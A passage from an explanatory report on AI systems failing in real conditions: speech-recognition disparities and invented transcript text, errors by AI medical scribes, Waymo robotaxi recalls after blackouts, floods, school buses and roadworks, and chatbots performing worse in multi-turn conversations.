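| Granite Speech 3.3 8B | 7.6 | 12.1 | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Black speakers get far better transcripts from the newer models than from wav2vec2-large, an older one. The difference in error rate between Black and white speakers is under one percentage point for Whisper large-v3, but Qwen3-ASR makes three times as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. Qwen3-ASR is still the better choice for Black speakers, because its error rate for them is 8.5%, compared with 10.2% for Whisper large-v3. Whisper large-v3 is slightly worse on Indian accents than Whisper small, so a bigger model does not necessarily help everyone.

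*Back to Basics* (2026) tested Whisper large-v3, GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 3 Pro, and found WERs in the low single digits for accented and older speakers of English. These are much lower than the 19% for Indian accents, probably because the accents and recordings were different. WERs were far higher for English-speaking children, at 21.7% for Whisper, 29.4% for GPT-4o Transcribe and 18.2% for Gemini. For accented, older and young speakers of Chinese, the three systems had error rates from 34% to over 60%.

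Some voice assistants now answer speech directly, without producing a transcript, so word error rate (WER) doesn't apply to them. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two such systems with spoken comprehension questions. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% correctly in a General American voice and 88.1% in a Mandarin-accented one, so its share of wrong answers almost doubled, from 6.2% to 11.9%.

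There is less evidence on speech impairments. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) lists worse results for people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome and dysarthria (weakness of the muscles used in speech). It also cites a study in which WER ranged from 15% to 34% for older adults with normal cognition and from 23% to 34% for those with memory complaints or cognitive impairment. The ranges overlap, so the speaking task seems to matter as well as the diagnosis.

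### Text that nobody spoke

A recogniser can also write fluent sentences that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 clips through Whisper twice in spring 2023 and looked for extra text that differed between the runs. The clips came from interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. When someone said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a line about softened butter in one run and a line about egg wash in the other. The researchers confirmed by hand that 187 clips, or 1.4%, had invented text. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any invention that Whisper repeated word for word.

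The team classed 38% of the affected transcripts as harmful, in three overlapping groups. Of all the affected transcripts, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained false associations such as invented names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% implied a false authority, for instance by thanking viewers or giving a web address. Many of the other inventions were harmless loops of repeated words.

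WER barely changes when a system invents text this rarely. The clips averaged about 14 words, so if 1.4% of them gained ten invented words each, the overall WER would rise by only one percentage point. Yet a reader can usually guess that "orchestra violence" means "orchestra violins", but has no such clue that a quotation was invented.

Invented text appeared in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from the control group. The researchers suspected that pauses were a cause, since the average clip was 41% non-speech for speakers with aphasia and 15% for the control group. Their regression supports a modest effect. With other factors held fixed, the coefficient of 0.951 implies that raising the non-speech share from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of invented text by e^(0.951 × 0.26), or about 1.28.

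When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 clips in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still invented text for only 12 of them. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI invented text for none, and the team concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison was unfair to Whisper, because the team had chosen the clips on which Whisper failed. Other recognisers also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on whispered speech, found that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for about a quarter of its noise recordings.

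Recordings with no speech are the hardest case. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of them. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 87% on a different set. Neither figure predicts how often a user will see invented text, because people usually transcribe recordings that contain speech. But a microphone left on during a medical examination can record long stretches without speech.

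### Errors in clinical notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. It can make errors in recognising the speech or summarising the conversation.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved 20 AI scribe vendors. The province's procurement agency gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical evaluators read the resulting notes. Nine systems invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. Accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. With no minimum mark for accuracy, a vendor could score zero on it and still win approval. Vendors also produced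 their notes offline, so they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients* reports the responsible minister's reply that these errors arose in testing, not in doctors' use. Officials also said they had no reports of patient harm, although about 5,000 doctors in the province use AI scribes, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers the inaccuracies a manageable risk given disciplined procurement and human review. Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate. But the lack of reports offers little reassurance, because a doctor who overlooks an error will not report it, and the province did not require the software to make doctors confirm that they had checked each note.

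*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations, producing 565 notes. AI models identified possible errors, and a panel of other AI reviews tried to refute each one. In 31.3% of the notes, there was at least one error that the panel did not refute. One scribe replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Two scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. When a patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, one scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

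Access to patient records, which the scribes lacked, might have prevented some of the invented names and dates. Without those two kinds of error, the figure falls to 24.8%. One of the three products received written transcripts instead of audio, so better speech recognition would not have prevented the verified errors found in 21.3% of its notes.

The 31.3% also depends on how strict the reviewers were. When Fox and colleagues gave the same AI model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of proposed errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Two clinicians upheld 32 of the 33 accepted errors they checked, but they also judged all 13 rejected errors in their samples to be genuine, so the strict instruction probably led the model to reject real errors.

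The error rate also depends on whether sentences or whole notes are counted. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 50 doctors found invented content in 1.47% of note sentences. If such errors were independent, a note of 25 sentences would have a 1 − 0.9853^25 = 31% chance of containing at least one. A vendor could then truthfully advertise a rate of 1.47% even though doctors would encounter invented content in 31% of such notes. In a vendor's own comparison, reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes, but also in 20% of physicians' notes.

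The auditor pointed to England as a better example because its health service told hospitals in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as medical devices. Yet *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 27 scribes were in use and none was regulated as a medical device. Either hospitals have not followed the guidance, or the auditor and Stanciuc mean different things by regulation.

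### Remedies and their evidence

Broader training data has the clearest support as a way to reduce recognition errors. *TRIDENT* (2025), a design for handling emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites work by Madden and colleagues in which Whisper Large had a word error rate (WER) of 89% on Jamaican Patois, while a smaller Whisper model had 30% after further training on Patois recordings. Their formula makes WER proportional to D^−0.269, where D is the amount of training data, so doubling the data cuts errors by about 17%. Halving the errors would take about 13 times as much data, which would be hard for a small speech community to supply.

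A developer can also adapt a recogniser to one speaker, usually by training it further on sentences that the person has recorded. This makes sense for someone whose speech is unusual but fairly stable. The Patois result shows that adaptation can work for a dialect, but it doesn't establish how many recordings one person would need. Making the recordings may also tire the people who would benefit most.

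To keep a recogniser from inventing text during silence, a voice activity detector can first mark the parts of a recording that contain speech, so that the recogniser transcribes only those. OpenAI added an option to skip silence shortly before the December 2023 retest, but Koenecke and colleagues did not use it, so their improved result does not show whether the option works. A strict detector will also cut out faint speech, much as the Thai eye-screening system rejected photographs that nurses could read, so testers need to count lost words as well as invented ones.

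Other fixes work inside the recogniser. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports over 80% less invented text on non-speech audio with no loss of accuracy on speech. Aparin and colleagues cut their rate of invented text from 87% to 27% with a small increase in word error rate. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) lists phrases that Whisper commonly invents so that software can filter them out, but such a filter could also delete a real "thank you".

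Checking one recogniser with another can miss errors that both make for the same reason. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers trained Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper on Whisper's transcripts, so both models can inherit its defects.

Keeping the audio lets a doctor or patient settle what was said. The evidence for this is indirect. Researchers found these errors by comparing the output with a recording or a reliable transcript, which nobody can do after a clinic has deleted both. But stored recordings are a privacy risk. The Auditor General of Ontario describes an unapproved transcription tool that recorded a hospital meeting and sent notes containing patient information to current and former staff. A clinic could keep recordings for a few weeks, with restricted access, and then delete them.

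Developers should report the word error rate (WER) for the worst group as well as the average, because an average can hide a high error rate in one group just as it can hide one in a rare condition. Across the six accents in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Whisper large-v3 has a simple average WER of 9.3% and a worst of 19.0%, while Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has an average of 6.2% and a worst of 8.0%. The worst group's error rate is more useful than the ratio between groups, because a developer can improve the ratio by making the software worse for everyone else. Ontario asked scribe vendors to describe how they controlled bias but did not ask for test results. A buyer could instead ask for the WER on its own patients' accents and the number of speakers tested for each accent.

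## Driverless taxis in blackouts, floods and roadworks

Much of the evidence about how driverless taxis handle floods, power cuts and roadworks comes from paid service on public roads, because testers can't rehearse every situation in advance. Most of that evidence concerns Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in more than ten American cities and gives over half a million rides a week. By its own figures, its cars crash much less often than human drivers. Between late 2025 and November 2026, however, they blocked streets during a power cut, drove into floodwater, passed stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes. Very little of this affects a crash rate.

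### The average record

The main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is by Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers the company's driverless miles up to the end of January 2025. The researchers found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

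The human benchmark covered the same kinds of vehicle, road and place as Waymo's driving. Such matching can reverse a result. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, so a robotaxi fleet with 2 injury crashes per million miles looks 25% worse. But if the fleet does 80% of its driving downtown, human drivers with the same mix would average 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4, and the fleet is about 41% better. Comparing only crashes with injuries or airbag deployments also excludes most of the minor bumps that human drivers never report.

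Waymo's later figures are similar. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that, in company data from 170 million miles, Waymo's cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, or had about 92% fewer such crashes per mile. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, mentions a newer company claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. The Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. The number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in a year, because more of them were on the road.

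Waymo has an interest in these results. Its employees chose the benchmarks, and the company supplied the mileage. Companies must report crashes of automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, so outsiders can check the crash counts, but they have no independent count of the miles driven.

Individual crashes raise the same difficulty. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported Waymo's statement that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that in its peer-reviewed model a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The braking was probably very good, but the model starts with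 the car already travelling at 17 mph, and a careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school where children and a crossing guard were present. NHTSA opened an investigation that covers how the cars are meant to behave near schools.

Two other limits matter more for the events of 2026. The peer-reviewed study ends ten months before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, so it is weak evidence about freeways. It also counts only crashes, so if a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anybody, the study records that distance as crash-free.

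### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare that estimating their rate takes a long time, even with a very large fleet. Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If deaths happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives r = −ln(0.05)/n, which is about 3/n.

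The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about 3/n. For 56.7 million miles, that is 5.3 per 100 million miles, more than four times the human average. After 170 million miles without a death, the bound would still be higher than average, at 1.8. The fleet would need 250 million miles to lower it to 1.2, and 1.25 billion to show that its death rate was at most a fifth of the human one. A single death would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, so the fleet would need 395 million miles instead of 250 million to reach 1.2.

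Researchers also have to decide which deaths to count. For example, a speeding driver might hit a robotaxi waiting at a red light and kill someone, which no change to the robotaxi's software would have prevented. Researchers can include or exclude such deaths, as long as they treat human drivers' crashes the same way. The figure of 1.2 is also an average over all roads and vehicles, so it is a much cruder benchmark than the matched ones for injuries.

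The rule assumes a constant failure rate, which is doubtful for a fleet whose software changes often. If a new release introduces a fault, the miles driven before that release provide no evidence about the fault. Anyone trying to certify a failure rate before release faces the same arithmetic limit, usually with far fewer miles of data.

### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 cars there, and many of them stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that tow-truck operators spent hours removing them. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles and called Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take its cars off the road. Waymo suspended the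 service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But in some cases a car first sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. This remote assistance is Waymo's main fallback when the software has low confidence in what to do. The worker answers a question or suggests an action but does not steer the car. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited in the road for replies.

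A small overload can cause long waits. Suppose 30 remote workers each handle one request a minute, and the fleet normally sends 10 a minute, so nobody waits. If a power cut raises the number to 40 a minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes ten minutes to reach the front. The stationary cars also obstruct other robotaxis, which may then send requests of their own.

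One pool of remote staff can support a large fleet because cars usually get into difficulty at different times and for unrelated reasons. A power cut leads to a common-cause failure, in which every car in the area meets the same problem within minutes. It can also take out the phone network. Axios quoted experts who suspected that the cars had lost contact with remote staff, in which case hiring more staff would not have helped. Waymo later attributed the stalls to the backlog of requests, and its account does not include how many cars stalled or for how long.

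The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith had considered both possibilities in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* before Waymo published its account. He also considered a third, that the cars may have rejected the remote staff's recommendations, and noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, staff have to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats every car as a separate case.

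When a single driverless taxi can't handle a situation, stopping is usually sensible. It removes most of the energy from any collision, and other drivers can steer around the car. But if a hundred cars stop in one district, they may leave no way around, even for an ambulance. The harm depends on how many cars stop at once and where, so testing cars one at a time can't measure it. Similarly, when the eye-screening system in Thailand refused a photograph, the harm depended on what happened to the patient afterwards.

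Smith wants a stricter standard for what counts as a safe stop. The industry classes Waymo's system as Level 4, which means that it handles all the driving and manages its own failures within its permitted area and conditions. Smith says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3, a lower category. This seems reasonable, because otherwise a system can qualify as Level 4 even when other road users have to deal with the car it has stopped.

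Waymo said the confirmation requests were a precaution from its early deployment that had been effective in smaller outages, and that it was adapting them to the current size of its fleet. It began sending the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively", and promised better emergency planning with the city. In the example above, cutting requests by 30% would bring them to 28 a minute, and no queue would form. However, cars would more often cross dark intersections without a human check.

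It is hard to tell how well this will work in a larger emergency. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor who studies the safety of automated vehicles, called the blackout a preview of an earthquake. He suggested mock disaster drills with city officials, which would at least test the fleet, the remote staff and the city's emergency services together.

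### Floodwater on a fast road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit during severe weather in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove into it. The failure was in the software's response, not in the sensors. Slowing down is reasonable for a puddle, but deep water can make a car uncontrollable even at low speed. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous because of the traffic behind.

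Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Such a recall is an official admission of a safety defect, but the cars rarely have to go to a garage because Waymo owns them all and can update them remotely. In this case, it had no software fix to send. Instead, on the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places where they were more likely to encounter a flooded high-speed road.

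The restriction was quick, but it apparently did not keep the cars out of all floods. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The company said it had "identified an area of improvement" and was working on additional software safeguards. That month, NHTSA reminded Waymo that it still had to give the regulator a description of the final remedy.

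### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a conflict between two instructions. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, which had previously caused no such trouble. Then a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. The software sometimes decided that a Waymo car correctly waiting for a school bus was in the way, and moved it past the stop arm. Pan and colleagues advise retesting after every change to catch side effects like this one, where altering one part of a system makes another part fail.

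Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. They updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and Waymo filed a recall in December. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

By late January 2026, the school district in Austin, Texas, had used bus cameras to document 23 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses, some of them after the update. Schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025. Both districts asked Waymo not to offer rides while pupils were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had suspended rides at those times or planned to. Austin was still making the request in January.

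One of the later cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

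The November update could not have prevented this, because the software had stopped the car correctly and the error came from the human fallback. Even reliable staff will make such errors if the cars use them often enough. If staff received 500 questions like this one a week and answered 99% of them correctly, five cars a week would pass a bus on mistaken advice.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning had human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses. The comparison is fair for judging whether robotaxis make the roads more dangerous. It is less helpful to a school district, which can't retrain every driver in Austin but can ask one company to change its software or operating hours.

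On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when every affected car had the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

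NHTSA's count shows that the problem continued after the update, but not whether the update helped. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the update and 30 in the nine school months after it, most would have come after the update even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to 3.3. A proper comparison needs the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered, which is why NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered one.

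Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. A car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it, and schools close for the summer. Monitoring every encounter with a school bus would give better evidence. Waymo's safety chief has said its cars handle thousands of school buses a week. If the figure is 5,000, the 3/n rule means that a fully monitored week without a violation would give an upper bound of 3/5,000, or 0.06% of encounters, which still allows three violations a week. Ten such weeks would lower the bound to about one violation every three weeks.

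### Freeway roadworks

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction.

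In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade says he was riding home with his fiancée in May when their robotaxi sped through roadworks with the police chasing it. He thought they were going to die. Waymo gave him three free rides, which he wasn't sure he would use.

Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the roadworks, or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, because in both cases a sensible rule overrode one that should have come first. The company took its cars off freeways on 19 May and recalled 3,871 of them. Its update made the software better at recognising roadworks, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car whenever it might be inside them. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered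 roadworks. The cars began to return to freeways on 25 June.

By the autumn the taxis were entering closed lanes again. Rivers, citing the recall documents, counts eight cases between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, a car briefly used the shoulder of a San Francisco freeway to try to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic.

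California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered places where construction crews were working, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with officials to resume freeway driving. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

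A fix for one scene often does not carry over to others that a person would consider much the same. People see a closed ramp, a gap between cones and a line of slow police cars as the same instruction to keep out. These scenes may have little in common as inputs to the software, since the first involves a sign, the second a row of small objects, and the third only moving vehicles. Engineers can replay recordings of past failures to confirm that the new version handles them, but this only shows that the fix works on known scenes, and the next roadworks may have a different layout.

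June's update could have reduced the failure rate even though the problem returned. Suppose roadworks come in ten equally common layouts, and cars wrongly enter one in a thousand of each. An update that works perfectly on four of the layouts cuts the failure rate by 40%. If the fleet then drives twice as far on freeways, the number of failures still rises by 20%. Waymo was adding freeway rides at the time, in Miami in May and in Austin in September. But the danger to a road worker depends on how many cars come through the cones, regardless of how many miles the fleet drives elsewhere.

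These failures also came in clusters, with five cars in one day, then seven, then three. Cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software, so when one makes an error, the next is much more likely to repeat it than a second human driver would be. Clustering also weakens the statistics, because the 3/n rule assumes independent events. If cars tend to fail seven at a time, n miles without a failure puts an upper limit of about 3/n per mile on the rate of clusters, and about seven times that on the rate of cars entering roadworks.

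Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One covered the closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a remedy at the end of the month. The other covered police officers directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the filing, describes a collision on 8 May. A car stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then hid the officer from view, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle. Waymo finished updating its cars to address this problem on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

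Press reports differ on the size of these two recalls. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for each, which appears to be the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes a report of 3,871. That figure matches the number in June's filing, so a reporter probably carried it over by mistake.

### Narrowing the envelope

An operator can keep a car away from conditions it can't yet handle by narrowing its operating envelope, or operational design domain. In California the domain depends partly on state permission. The DMV approved a larger domain for Waymo on 21 November 2025, and Waymo then asked a second state agency, in *Advice Letter 0004*, to approve the accompanying passenger safety plan. The ban of November 2026 took freeways back out of the domain.

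The main advantage of narrowing the conditions in which the cars drive is speed, because it can be done before anyone understands the fault. Waymo restricted driving near possible floods on the day of the San Antonio incident, and took its cars off freeways the day after seven of them entered the Bay Area roadworks. Software fixes took much longer.

| Problem | Vehicles recalled | First event in the recall | Software fix complete | Days between |
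|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 56 |
| Roadworks (June recall) | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 79 |
| Floodwater | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | In development in May 2026 | – |
| Police hand signals | 4,488 | 8 May 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 182 |
| Closed freeway lanes (November recall) | 4,488 | October 2026 | In development in late November 2026 | – |

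To narrow the operating envelope, an operator has to know where or when a condition will occur. Freeways are easy to exclude because they are on the map. Floods are harder because water can rise in a street where none was forecast. School buses travel everywhere, but at known hours, so the request from Austin and Atlanta was a practical way to narrow the envelope. A power cut comes without warning, when cars are already in the affected streets, so the operator needs a good way to get them off the road. Waymo eventually did this in San Francisco by directing its cars to pull over and park before returning to their depots in waves.

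Service restrictions have drawbacks for passengers too. Someone who can't get a robotaxi in a storm may drive their own car into the same flood, and if Waymo's crash figures are right, most people are safer in the robotaxi. A ban on freeways also moves some trips to surface streets, where there are more pedestrians and cyclists. A fleet that suspends service in bad weather will have fewer crashes per mile even if its software has not improved, so a fair human benchmark should also exclude driving in bad weather.

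The DMV will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Meanwhile, Waymo is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 10,000, it would need 30,000 encounters with closures and no wrong entries. The encounters would have to be at largely separate roadworks, because a hundred cars passing the same cones on the same night provide little more evidence than one car.

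## Chatbots that do well in tests and worse in conversation

A chatbot relies on what its user types, whereas a driverless taxi collects most of its information with its own sensors. Developers usually test chatbots with complete, well-written questions, but a person with a headache may begin with "my head hurts" and mention a stiff neck five messages later, or never. The way users provide information is therefore an operating condition too, and a chatbot that answers complete questions very well can do badly in an ordinary conversation.

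### A trial with members of the public

Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a randomised trial in which 1,298 members of the public judged medical scenarios. The language models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios when tested alone. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). A health service that relied on the models' own score would expect almost three times as many correct answers as its patients would reach.

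These two figures don't show whether people are better off with a chatbot than without one. The models would be helping if people using their usual sources identified 25% of conditions, but making things worse if those people identified 45%. The models' own score would be 94.9% in either case. A health service therefore also needs to know how well its patients do without a chatbot.

A conversation can fail because the user leaves out an important fact, the model misjudges the facts it has, or the user doesn't take up a correct suggestion. Suppose users mention every important fact in 60% of conversations, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and users adopt that answer 60% of the time. If all other conversations fail, 34% succeed (0.60 × 0.95 × 0.60). The success rate is also 34% if users mention every important fact in 90% of conversations but adopt correct answers only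 40% of the time (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.40). In the first case, better questions from the model could raise the share of conversations that include every important fact to 90%, and the success rate to 51%. In the second, even perfect questions would raise the success rate only to 38%, so designers should work on how the model presents its conclusions.

Doctors deal with missing facts by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one in 66 cases. Patients often describe their problems vaguely or play them down, so doctors have to ask questions. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that language models have the information needed to choose those questions, but are trained to continue the text in front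 of them and please the user, not to ask. This argument about training is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

### Newer models and patients' own words

The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in 2024, so its figures may not apply to current models. The more recent evidence in this section comes from benchmarks, which can use patients' words but don't involve a patient who has to act on the answer.

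*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) divided medical dialogues into stages and tested what 11 models would tell the patient to do at each one. A short prompt about the task improved 10 of the 11. But when the correct step was to ask for more information, the prompted models did so only 33.5% of the time and often recommended care instead.

Models may also use the facts they do receive poorly. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested six models on triage (judging how urgently a patient needs care) as a conversation unfolded. Their performance levelled off partway through, and the remaining evidence made little difference. The models' ratings also agreed with one another more than with the correct ratings. A patient who asks a second chatbot may therefore get the same wrong answer, which is another example of common-cause failure.

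*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on threads of questions from real patients. GPT-5 scored 75.2 on the opening questions and 59.0 on the first follow-ups, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5's lead therefore shrank from 17.0 points to 8.8. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, which could explain part of the fall.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), by contrast, five models chose the right level of urgency more often for patient-style messages (70.1%) than for matched cases in an exam format that made them pick a letter (63.6%). Everyday wording alone therefore probably doesn't explain the Oxford result.

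### One instruction in several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a user reveals a task gradually. They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces called shards. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight, then supplies the numbers in later messages, ending with the melting rate. A model that answers before learning about the melting will probably say three hours, but the right answer is five.

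A second model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task and ran each instruction ten times, which produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, and scores fell by an average of 39%.

The researchers also listed all the pieces in a single message. Scores then averaged 95.1% of those for the original instruction, so the new wording caused little of the loss. The results for GPT-4.1, on a scale from 0 to 100, show the pattern.

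| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for data tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Laban and colleagues found that models tended to give a full answer too early, filling gaps with assumptions, and then kept relying on that answer after the user supplied new facts. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and neglected those in between. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they reply, had the same problems. Their replies were about a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

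Splitting a task doesn't always hurt performance. When the researchers gave two models a document to translate two sentences at a time, scores barely changed, because the models could translate each new pair without revising their earlier work. In the problem about Jay's snowballs, by contrast, a new fact changes the whole answer.

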